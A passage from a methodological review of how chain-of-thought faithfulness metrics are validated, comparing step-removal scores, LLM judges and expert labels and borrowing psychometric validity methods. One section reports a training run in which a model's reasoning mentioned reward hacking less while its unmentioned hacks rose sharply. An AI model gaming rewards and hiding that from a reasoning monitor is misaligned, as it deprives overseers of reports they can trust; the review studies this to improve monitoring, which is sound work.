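| Probability of B, full trace | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Without step 1 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Without step 2 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
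| Without step 3 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Step-removal score | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The first model can rebuild the equation from the question, but each deletion removes one of the second model's few reasons for choosing B. The score measures how much the model's answer depends on the text, which Angdembay and colleagues call the coupling between answer and reasoning.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites earlier experiments that found this kind of recovery, in which models often reached the same conclusion after someone disrupted the logic of their reasoning. It takes this as a sign that the answer doesn't always match the written reasoning. On the newer account, the same recovery can be a sign that the model understood the problem.

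The account explains less about wrong answers. A genuine reasoning error may be as hard to reproduce as a guess, because a model that made an error in step 2 may get that step right when it has to redo it, which lowers its probability for the wrong answer. That would explain why the two averages for wrong answers are so close (0.371 and 0.397), but this is speculation.

### Detecting mistakes instead of unfaithfulness

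About two-thirds of the unfaithful traces in this set end in a wrong answer, compared with 30% of the faithful ones. Someone with an answer key could therefore mark every wrong answer "unfaithful", without reading any reasoning, and do fairly well. Angdembay and colleagues used this as a baseline. In the table, anything above 0.5 is in the intended direction:

| Signal | All traces | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
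|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Prefix instability | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.519 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| LLM judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

*Prefix instability*, which measures how much the model's answer probabilities change as each step is added, is also inverted. This only weakly confirms the step-removal result, because the two metrics are so similar. The unsupported steps are those that a separate language model classified as not following from the question and the earlier steps.

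Only the LLM judge did better than the answer key. The judge's figures come from all 1,303 labelled traces, and the answer key scores 0.703 on the same traces, so the comparison is fair. The judge never saw the correct answers, but its scores predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.684, so part of its success may come from spotting mistakes. Spotting mistakes can't explain its results within the last two columns, because each contains only correct answers or only wrong ones.

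Only the judge was detectably better than chance on wrong answers, where most of the labelled unfaithfulness is, though the intervals for the other metrics are wide enough to allow a modest effect. An auditor who used the others to decide which traces to read would tend to pick out wrong answers, and would then have no good way of telling which traces were unfaithful and which were honest mistakes.

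### A repeat without annotators

The experts might have been wrong about which traces were faithful. Angdembay and colleagues therefore repeated the test on their hint-flip traces, in which a model answered wrongly at first, then correctly after a hint that it didn't mention. No annotator labelled these traces, and the genuine traces in the comparison also end in correct answers. The AUROC of step removal was 0.389 (0.301 to 0.481) for Llama and 0.251 (0.166 to 0.350) for Qwen. When the hint was instead a note about what the answer key lists, the AUROC was 0.390 for Llama and 0.270 for Qwen.

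The repeat is less independent than it looks, because the genuine traces all come from problems the model had just solved unaided. The model is likely to solve them again when a step is missing, so these traces will get low scores whether or not they are faithful. The repeat supports the claim that step-removal scores depend on what a model can re-derive. It is weaker evidence that the metric ranks faithful traces below unfaithful ones in general, because the selection of traces favoured that result.

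Validating a new detector against step removal can also mislead researchers. Angdembay and colleagues mention a signal that correlated 0.87 with the step-removal score but did no better than chance against the human labels. Anyone who had used step removal as the criterion would have reported an excellent detector. A signal can correlate 0.87 with the step-removal score and still be uncorrelated with the labels, as long as the step-removal score's own correlation with the labels is less than $\sqrt{1-0.87^2}$, or about 0.49. Most faithfulness metrics correlate with the labels well below that limit.

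### Testing the metric's assumption

A wrong sign can have several causes, and they need different remedies. For step removal, the most likely cause is the false assumption that a model always needs a faithful trace to reach its answer.

Researchers could test this by asking each question several times without a CoT and recording how often the model reaches the same answer. If recovery causes the inversion, the inversion should be strongest on questions the model can answer unaided and should shrink or disappear on questions it can't. If it were just as strong on both, the recovery account would be wrong. The hint-flip comparison doesn't settle this because its genuine and unfaithful traces also differ in whether the model can reach the answer unaided.

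### Accuracy as a confounder

A confounder is a third factor that affects both the metric and the label. Accuracy is the obvious candidate, and it had already confounded an earlier metric. To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues measured how often each model gave the same answer with and without a CoT, and treated a high rate as a sign of unfaithfulness. But a model that is right 95% of the time in both conditions must give the same answer to at least 90% of the questions, whether or not its CoT is faithful.

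Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They found that weak models also tended to repeat their answers, because they favoured a particular letter regardless of the question. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options and measured how often the model chose the same letter again, without a CoT either time. They then divided the original score by that rate:

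$$\text{normalised unfaithfulness}=\frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by the CoT}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}.$$

Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the score before the correction and 74% after it. This made Bentham and colleagues doubt that the score measured faithfulness at all.

Some of that 74% comes from the correction itself. Suppose there are four options and the CoT never changes a model's answer. A model that always picks A gives the same letter after every shuffle and scores 1/1 = 1. A model that always answers correctly gives the same letter a quarter of the time, since the right answer has usually moved, and scores 1/0.25 = 4. The second model looks four times as unfaithful only because it answers correctly. The models in the 2024 study are out of date, but this arithmetic applies to any model.

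Comparing traces that have the same value of a suspected confounder tests whether it explains the result. With step removal, the inversion remains among traces with correct answers, so accuracy can't fully explain it. Difficulty might still contribute, because some correctly answered questions are harder than others.

Trace length is another confounder researchers can check this way. On correct answers, counting unsupported steps gives an AUROC of 0.622 across the full set of labelled traces, but counting all steps gives 0.620. When Angdembay and colleagues used the fraction of unsupported steps instead, the AUROC fell to 0.528, no better than chance. The step-removal result hardly changed when they controlled for length.

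### Pooling unlike groups

A metric can point the right way in every group but the wrong way when the groups are pooled, which is a form of Simpson's paradox. This is a real risk on FaithCoT-Bench because in nearly half of the pairs used to compute the AUROC, the faithful trace has a correct answer and the unfaithful trace has a wrong one.

Imagine a metric that works moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.60 both among correct answers and among wrong ones. Suppose it also gives every wrong answer a higher score than every correct answer, perhaps because wrong answers tend to come from harder questions. Its pairs would look like this, beside the real figures for step removal:

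| Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace | Share of pairs | Imaginary metric | Step removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 23% | 0.60 | 0.333 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20% | 0.60 | 0.470 |
| Correct | Wrong | 47% | 0 | 0.300 |
| Wrong | Correct | 10% | 1 | – |
| All | All | 100% | 0.36 | 0.349 |

The two metrics have almost the same overall AUROC, yet the imaginary one is sound within each group, so the overall 0.349 doesn't prove by itself that step removal is inverted. The 0.333 among correct answers is better evidence. Pooling does make the overall result look worse. The pairs in the third row lower the AUROC more than twice as much as those in the first, because there are more of them and their AUROC is lower.

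Pooling can also inflate a metric's score. The judge's AUROC on wrong answers was 0.679 when traces from four models were pooled, but between 0.60 and 0.66 for each model separately. Part of the pooled figure comes from comparing one model's traces with another's, which doesn't help someone monitoring a single model.

To check for this problem, researchers should report the metric's direction for each group, including each model, as well as overall. Step removal scored 0.43 for one of the two open models and 0.29 for the other, so the inversion is much stronger in the second. On the biomedical questions, with only 40 traces per model, it scored close to chance.

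### Chance in small samples

A significant result can also have the wrong sign by chance. Statisticians call this a *Type S error* (S for "sign"). It is rare when the true effect is large or there are many cases, but common when the metric is weak and the sample is small.

Suppose a metric's true AUROC is 0.52, so that it is slightly better than guessing. The sample sizes below are those of Llama's correct answers, Qwen's correct answers, and the whole set of 633 traces. The percentages are calculated from the usual approximation for the AUROC's sampling error, at the 5% significance level:

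| Unfaithful and faithful traces | Chance of a significant result | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 26 and 137 | 6% | 18% |
| 48 and 152 | 7% | 12% |
| 221 and 412 | 13% | 2% |

With 26 unfaithful traces, nearly one significant result in five would point the wrong way. The rest would exaggerate the metric's performance. An AUROC has to be above about 0.62 to be significant in a sample that small, so these results would be at least six times as far from chance (0.5) as the true AUROC of 0.52.

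Statistical significance gives little protection against a chance reversal when a researcher searches many combinations of model and subject and sees only the result that passed the test. Repeating the measurement on new traces would show whether the sign stays the same. Chance is a plausible explanation for a reversal found this way in a single model and subject, but not for the inversion of step removal over all 633 traces.

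### Labels that err with the metric

The error may be in the labels instead, as in the earlier example of a judge misled by smooth prose. For step removal, this would mean that the experts approved traces from models that could easily redo the problem, whether or not those traces were faithful. They might well do this, because such traces are probably clear and complete.

Testing whether misled experts caused the inversion requires labels that don't come from reading the traces. The hint-flip traces provide some, and the inversion persisted there. An inversion can therefore occur without misled experts, though they could still have exaggerated it in FaithCoT-Bench. A stronger test would be to intervene on each trace in a random sample of the annotated set and check whether the experts' error rate differs between traces with high and low step-removal scores.

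### Right on average and wrong on each question

Researchers use scores for two purposes: to estimate how good a model's outputs are on average, and to choose between outputs for the same prompt. Landesberg separates the kinds of validity that these uses require. Let $S_{x,i}$ be the judge's score for response $i$ to prompt $x$, and $O_{x,i}$ the reference score. Each splits into an average for the prompt and a deviation from that average:

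$$S_{x,i}=\mu^S_x+\varepsilon^S_{x,i},\qquad O_{x,i}=\mu^O_x+\varepsilon^O_{x,i}.$$

A judge has *level validity* if some calibration function $f$ makes its average score for a system equal to that system's true average. It has *directional validity* if the deviations $\varepsilon^S$ and $\varepsilon^O$ correlate by more than a chosen threshold, meaning that the judge tends to put responses to the same prompt in the right order. Landesberg shows that a judge can have either one without the other. We can see how with an invented faithfulness metric and two models that answer the same two questions:

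| Question | Model | True faithfulness | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | B | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | A | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | B | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Both models have a true average faithfulness of 0.55, and the metric gives both 0.55. Over the four traces, the metric correlates 0.72 with the truth, but on each question it scores the less faithful trace higher. The correlation is high only because question 1's traces are more faithful than question 2's.

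Conversely, a metric that ranked every trace correctly but scored them all between 0.90 and 0.91 would have directional validity, even though its raw scores would be useless as estimates of how faithful a model is.

A calibration curve usually makes scores more accurate without changing their order, so it can't fix a metric that points the wrong way. If $S_1>S_2$ and $f$ is strictly increasing, then $f(S_1)>f(S_2)$, so a judge that preferred the worse response before calibration will still prefer it afterwards. Landesberg confirmed this with five LLM judges, whose overall correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23% on average after calibration, while their ability to choose between responses barely changed.

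In the chatbot experiment described earlier, the judge also picked the best of four responses to each prompt. Its choices captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones, partly because it gave both responses the same score in about two-thirds of the pairs it compared. Easy test sets can also inflate the overall correlation. When Landesberg added deliberately bad responses, it rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating similar responses.

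Within prompts, this judge's scores correlated weakly but still positively with the reference scores. The experiment was about reply quality rather than faithfulness, but researchers could run the same check on a faithfulness metric by sampling several traces per question from one model.

### When training changes the direction

A metric can stop pointing the right way as a model is trained. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Training put pressure on both the model's written reasoning and its solutions to avoid reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

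*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage of the report in which hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent during the run. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Measuring hacking by counting those terms would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

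If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80, only about a tenth. The word count therefore seems to have exaggerated even the decline in open discussion.

Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. But the run was small, and the features associated with hacking are themselves a proxy.

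None of the tests described so far would have caught this problem if run only once, before training. Researchers need to measure the behaviour separately from the words throughout training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* plots the rate of reward hacking next to a count of hacking-related terms in the reasoning, so readers can see whether the two diverge.

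### Does reversing the sign repair the metric?

Reversing the sign of step removal would give it an AUROC of 0.651, making it one of the better metrics in the audit. But this works only if researchers choose the sign on one dataset and confirm that it holds on others, for each group and model where they want to use the metric.

Choosing the sign and measuring success on the same traces guarantees a result of at least 0.5. With 26 unfaithful and 137 faithful traces, a metric with no information would average about 0.55 under this procedure. Angdembay and colleagues disclose that they chose the sign on the full data, but with 633 traces the advantage from doing so is only about 0.02, so it accounts for little of the 0.651.

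Consistency across groups is a bigger problem. The reversed score gets 0.667 on correct answers but 0.530 on wrong ones, where its interval (0.462 to 0.598) includes 0.5. A user who didn't know whether an answer was correct therefore wouldn't know whether to trust the score. The score also varies by model, at 0.71 for one and 0.57 for the other, though it points the same way for both. Other metrics may change direction between models. CC-SHAP pointed in opposite directions for Qwen and Gemma on one of Zaman and Srivastava's tasks, although the labels for that task were doubtful.

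The reversed metric also scores a trace as *unfaithful* whenever the answer depends on its steps. That may work on questions that a model can usually still solve when a step is missing. But suppose a model can multiply two six-digit numbers only by writing down each partial product and adding them up. Deleting a line would ruin its result, so the reversed metric would score an accurate record of the calculation as unfaithful. The sign that works on FaithCoT-Bench could therefore be wrong on harder problems, where the written reasoning matters most.

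Angdembay and colleagues suggest that deletion scores may still be useful as measures of coupling. A high score would then mean that the model's answer depended on the text, whether the text was an honest calculation or an excuse, so the score wouldn't need reversing.

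## What do the methods of psychological testing add?

Researchers who call step removal a measure of coupling keep the same score but change their claim about what it measures. Psychologists have made many corrections of this kind, because anxiety and intelligence, like faithfulness, can't be observed directly. Their methods show how to learn something from several imperfect measures at once, although they can't produce a correct faithfulness label for a trace.

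### When the standard is no better than the test

Early testers usually checked a new test against an outside criterion, such as a teacher's opinion or a psychiatrist's rating. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, a psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and compares dot-counting with a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity. One patient counts no dots but is rated rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the patient was rather easy-going, but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the disagreement is weak evidence against the test.

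A criterion can omit part of the construct. The number of hours since an animal last ate is an imperfect measure of hunger because it leaves out how much energy the animal has used. A criterion can also include something irrelevant, as when a teacher's judgement of a child's intelligence reflects the child's personality or study habits. The expert labels in FaithCoT-Bench may have both faults. They miss influences that leave no sign in the text, and they may partly reflect whether the answer was right.

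Checking the criterion against a better one doesn't help much, since the better one needs checking too. Cronbach and Meehl borrow the phrase "infinite frustration" for this search. But people can come to trust a test more than the criterion first used to validate it. People first judged temperature by touch, and a column of mercury was credible because it roughly agreed with them. They then found that different observers got the same reading, that samples of one material all melted at nearly the same reading, and that physics could explain why. When a hand and a thermometer disagree, we now trust the thermometer. Researchers could likewise come to trust a faithfulness metric over expert judgment, but the metric would first have to do better than the experts at something else, such as predicting which answers change when researchers remove a hint from the prompt.

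### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl propose writing down a theory of what the construct should be related to, what it shouldn't be related to, and what should change it, rather than looking for one decisive criterion. They call this theory a *nomological network*, meaning a network of laws.

Suppose a test of anxiety correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure academic ambition rather than anxiety. In further studies, it correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt thinking, but hardly at all with career aims. A measure of ambition should correlate with career aims, so anxiety becomes the better explanation.

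A network for faithfulness might include the predictions that rewording a trace doesn't change its score, that a faithful account of one answer helps readers predict the answers to related questions, and that scores fall when researchers train a model to conceal a hint. The network also includes step removal's assumption that the answer depends on the steps. After the inversion, researchers could limit that assumption to steps the model can't redo. Cronbach and Meehl allow such repairs but warn that people have often passed off rationalisation as validation. A repair should lead to a new prediction that could fail, as this one does for questions the model can't answer unaided.

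Researchers have no general rule for deciding whether the measure or the theory is wrong when the two conflict. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

The network can also put limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is independent of knowledge by definition, at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a practical problem that requires some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% of the variation reflects creativity, which puts the share between 36% and 84%. By the same arithmetic, if a faithfulness metric correlated 0.5 with correctness,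 at most 75% of its reliable variation could reflect faithfulness. But this assumes that faithfulness and correctness are independent, and in the FaithCoT-Bench labels they aren't, so the limit would be too low.

A range like this is more useful than a significant p-value. Cronbach and Meehl say that rejecting the null hypothesis is not enough, because the task is to state *how* valid a test is. Psychologists have seldom done this. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

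### Interpretations and causes

Later theorists disagreed about what researchers validate. Freiesleben describes the view of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who held that researchers validate an interpretation or use of a score, and that they do so by laying out the evidence and assumptions behind it. On this view, step removal could be valid as a measure of coupling but not of faithfulness. Likewise, a judge that misses a third of unfaithful traces may be good enough to decide which traces an auditor reads first, but not to certify a model as safe.

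This approach requires people to say what they want a score for. Freiesleben sees a weakness in how little it helps with defining the construct. Two teams could each make a careful argument for a "faithfulness" score and mean different things by the word.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, correlations alone cannot establish validity. Step removal would not meet the definition because its scores seem to vary mainly with how easily the model can redo the missing step.

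Freiesleben rejects this definition for capabilities such as reasoning, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Interpretability research could in principle settle this, but so far it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition. The definition seems to suit faithfulness better, because faithfulness is a relation between a text and a computation, both of which exist. It is less clear that faithfulness is a single attribute, since a trace can omit one cause of an answer and still accurately report the steps that led to it, as Zaman and Srivastava's work on hints suggests.

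### Subjects that researchers can take apart

Cronbach and Meehl rated experiments above passive observation. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test probably measures something that matters in school. If only the score improves, the test's validity is poor. Google's small training run resembles the second case, because it reduced mentions of hacking without reducing the hacking.

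Experimenters can rarely go much further than this with people, but they can record a language model's internal state, replace it, and put it back. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) builds on Egon Brunswik's lens model, a 1950s model of human judgement that separates the useful cues in a situation from the way a judge uses them. In people, psychologists have to infer cue use from the judgements. The paper splits cue use into what a network represents about the text and how it turns that representation into an answer, and researchers can examine both stages directly.

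One task was to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Who wrote each text was known, so there was a proper criterion. Probes on the activations of six open models separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers didn't, and often rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. A general reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain this, because it would lower every text's score alike and leave their order unchanged.

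Laubrock then copied internal states from one version of a model into another to find where training had changed the answers. In the two models with published checkpoints from each training stage, the states that transferred the change from the middle layers onward were those for the question and other words after the text, not those for the text itself. In another of Laubrock's experiments, adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data improved its judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but inverted its judgements of chat messages.

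An LLM judge of faithfulness could fail in the same way. If its scores were inverted, a researcher could train a probe on its activations to see whether the judge represents faithfulness but scores it wrongly, or doesn't represent it at all. More labelled examples might fix the scoring in the first case, though the chat messages show that correct labels from one kind of text can make the answers worse on another. But the probe needs trustworthy labels, which Laubrock had for authorship and nobody has for faithfulness on ordinary traces.

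### Two constructs, two methods

Most validation studies of faithfulness metrics report a single correlation or AUROC between one metric and one set of labels. Campbell and Fiske (1959) explain in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. A single result can't separate the two, so researchers need to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and look at all the correlations together.

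In one early study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with courtesy on a word-association test. The ratings seem to have reflected a general impression of each child much more than the child's courtesy.

They also describe reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between very different ways. Agreement between two LLM judges that read the same trace is close to the reliability end. Agreement between a judge and a human annotator is somewhat closer to the validity end, but both still read the text.

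To see how the table works for faithfulness, suppose researchers score 400 traces. An LLM judge rates how faithful each trace is and, without an answer key, how likely the answer is to be correct. A perturbation test measures the same two constructs. For faithfulness, it rewords the trace and records how often the model keeps its answer, as in the paraphrasing test of Lanham and colleagues. For correctness, it rewords the question and again records how often the model keeps its answer, on the theory that right answers are more stable. These are invented correlations, with each score's reliability in brackets:

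| | Judge: faithfulness | Judge: correctness | Perturbation: faithfulness | Perturbation: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: faithfulness | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge: correctness | 0.60 | (0.92) | | |
| Perturbation: faithfulness | 0.15 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Perturbation: correctness | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | (0.88) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. The first is that two measures of the same trait should correlate significantly, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing. The two correctness scores meet it, with a correlation of 0.50. The two faithfulness scores correlate at 0.15, which is significant with 400 traces (p ≈ 0.003), but each accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. Noise explains little of this weakness, because correcting for the scores' reliabilities raises the correlation only to 0.15 / √(0.90 × 0.85), or 0.17.

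Two measures of a trait should also correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of a different trait made by a different method. Faithfulness fails this requirement too, since the judge's faithfulness score correlates 0.15 with the other faithfulness score but 0.30 with the perturbation test's correctness score. Campbell and Fiske note that the requirement may seem too obvious to mention, but that published tests often fail it.

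The next requirement, which is harder to meet, is that two measures of one trait should agree more than measures of two different traits that share a method. The two faithfulness measures have a correlation of 0.15, far below the correlation between faithfulness and correctness within the judge's scores (0.60) or within the perturbation test's (0.55). The judge probably gives high marks on both scales to clear, confident writing, and both perturbation scores are high for any model that seldom changes its answer. Even correctness narrowly fails, with a correlation of 0.50 between its two measures. Campbell and Fiske thought psychological tests typically failed this requirement, so failing it is less damaging than failing the previous one.

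Finally, the traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods researchers use. With only two traits there is no pattern to compare, so a real study should add a third, such as fluency or trace length.

Someone who saw only the 0.60 in this table might wrongly take it as proof that models reason more faithfully when they are right. Campbell and Fiske give a real example of this kind of mistake. In interviews, attitudes to one's father and one's boss correlated 0.64, which looked like evidence for a general attitude to authority. But the interview measure of attitudes to the boss correlated −0.10 with a checklist measure of the same thing.

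The table can't show which faithfulness score is flawed. The judge could be measuring plausibility, the perturbation test could be measuring stability, or both could be bad. Each could also be measuring a real but different part of what people call faithfulness. Researchers would have to intervene on the model to find out.

A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with a measure of something else. A social intelligence test from the 1930s had separate parts on memory, humour and recognising people's moods. The parts correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but the humour part correlated 0.48 with a comprehension test from a general mental ability scale. Campbell and Fiske call this a classic case of invalidation, because there was no sign of a separate social intelligence. A faithfulness metric has the same fault if it mostly detects wrong answers.

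### Are benchmarks valid by these standards?

Most attempts to apply these methods to AI concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* reviews 445 of them, with 29 experts as reviewers. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, especially for properties such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers were generous about what counted. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review's own labels are also imperfect. On 46 papers that two reviewers coded, agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.52.

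In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models in the same order. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded eight benchmarks that had technical problems or no longer separated the models. Reasoning benchmarks mostly agreed with one another. Benchmarks for bias, refusal of harmful requests and safety detection often didn't, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero.

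The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks, so there was little evidence that the two kinds measure different abilities. Refusal and over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests, looked more distinct because models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. But a strong inverse relation could also mean that both measure a single trait, readiness to refuse, and score it in opposite directions.

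Real benchmarks show a pattern like the judge's 0.60 in the invented table. When Desai and colleagues predicted how strongly two benchmarks would correlate, a shared scoring format had a larger effect (0.275) than a shared concept (0.138). When they reduced format to whether or not an LLM judge scored the benchmark, its effect rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer helped predict the correlation. Results from judge-scored benchmarks may therefore agree partly because a judge scored them.

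They also found that BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, seems to be mislabeled. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must decide which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

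### One ability or several

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, which makes it hard to separate their abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this problem with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables behind many correlated scores. The analysis used results from 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks.

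A standard analysis produced one main factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared and was related to model size (R² = 0.47). Kearns concluded that this factor reflected size rather than an ability, and built a version of the analysis that includes size and allows scores to level off near 0% and 100%. In place of the main factor, this version produced three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

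The split doesn't seem to come from including size, though. Kearns also tried a version with the levelling-off but without size, and it gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). Size also explains only part of what the tasks have in common, since removing its effect lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

Kearns's version also predicted scores on held-out tasks with a lower average error than an existing method, 1.16 compared with 1.47, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The work is good evidence that the number of abilities a researcher finds can depend on which curve shape the researcher chooses, but much weaker evidence about which abilities models have.

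### Four measures of shared languages

Benchmarks score answers. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, applied a similar approach to metrics computed from activations. The construct was cross-lingual sharing, or how far a model uses the same internal representations for different languages. They compared four metrics on 21 models from five families:

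- CKA checks whether sentences that are close together in one language are also close together in another.
- ANC checks whether individual neurons respond in the same way to a sentence and its translation.
- GMM dominance compresses the activations to a few main directions, then counts how many words look more typical of another language than of their own.
- ILO takes each word's five nearest neighbours among the activations and checks how many other languages they come from.

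As a criterion, they trained each model on tasks in English and tested it in up to nine other languages. A model that shares representations should transfer more of what it learned. Holmström and colleagues don't treat transfer as ground truth, because it also depends on things like vocabulary and how much text in each language the model has seen. They therefore checked whether each correlation survived several controls:

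| Metric | Correlation with transfer | Controlling for model size | Tasks with a significant link | p-value within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

Only ILO passed every control. ANC looks nearly as good in the first three columns, but its success came from differences between families, which also differ in their design and training data. ILO's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. Its p-value of 0.014 would rise to 0.056 after a simple correction for testing four metrics, and with so few models, the tests could easily miss a real link for ANC. ILO also resembles the criterion in form, since both depend on how the languages mix locally. Holmström and colleagues recommend ILO as the metric that passed their controls,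 but say they have not validated it as a measure of sharing.

They also found out why GMM dominance went wrong. It gave the same score, 0.03, to XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, and OPT-6.7B, a mostly English one, although XGLM transferred far better (0.55 compared with 0.41). In models with high scores, the compression had kept only two directions out of a thousand or more. Probes could identify a word's language with 96% to 99% accuracy from the discarded directions, but only at chance level from the two that remained. Languages therefore appeared indistinguishable under the metric because the compression had removed the information about language. A psychologist who suspected a similar fault in a questionnaire could not have confirmed it by looking inside the respondents.

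### Reaching the right label for the right reason

A metric can agree with its criterion and still measure something else. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) discusses this problem for language models that label texts for social scientists. In one study it cites, ChatGPT and human raters judged from speed-dating transcripts whether people were attracted to each other. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but neither correlated more than about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both had treated negative words as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations they weren't.

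Pita's remedy, *grain calibration*, comes from Messick's requirement that a test engage the process its theory describes. Suppose a model must label texts that express moral concern about harm. The researcher splits the concept into yes-or-no questions. Does the text mention suffering? Is a living being's welfare at stake? Does the writer take a moral stance on it? The model must quote the words that support each answer, and a stated formula combines the answers into a label. The researcher fits the formula to human labels and looks at the weights. If nearly all the weight is on the first question, the label mostly reflects harm-related words, so a hospital's injury report would also get the label.

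A faithfulness judge could work this way, with separate questions about whether a trace mentions a hint and whether it presents the hint as a reason. This would show how the judge reached its verdict, but not how the model that wrote the trace reached its answer. A researcher who keeps rewriting the questions until the weights look right may also only be fitting the sample, so the final version would need to be tested on new texts.

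Grain calibration is mainly a proposal so far. Pita leaves the full demonstration to a later paper and accepts that a mistaken theory would produce a valid measure of the wrong construct. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) applies the method to the Portuguese model AMALIA and adds that passing it doesn't show that the labels predict anything else or hold for other populations.

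Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* lists five things to check in a claim about a circuit: whether the claimed mechanism is a clear concept, whether the measuring tool is trustworthy, whether experiments show that the components cause the behavior, whether the result holds elsewhere, and whether the written description goes beyond the evidence. The order matters because a causal experiment with a bad tool proves little. In one example, researchers swapped activations to test a claimed mechanism, and the outputs changed as predicted at a rate of 0.48, only slightly above the 0.44 for random directions.

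No published circuit has yet met all five of the checklist's requirements. That judgment is also a measurement, and it would be more convincing if independent assessors gave the same circuits the same grades.

### Can methods for people work on models?

Psychologists usually test hundreds of unrelated people. AI researchers have far fewer models to test, and many are closely related. Holmström and colleagues estimate that their 21 models amount to about five independent cases for comparisons between families. With five independent cases, even a rank correlation of 0.90 has a two-sided p-value of 0.08. Desai and colleagues partly address this by resampling whole families instead of single models, so their intervals better reflect the uncertainty.

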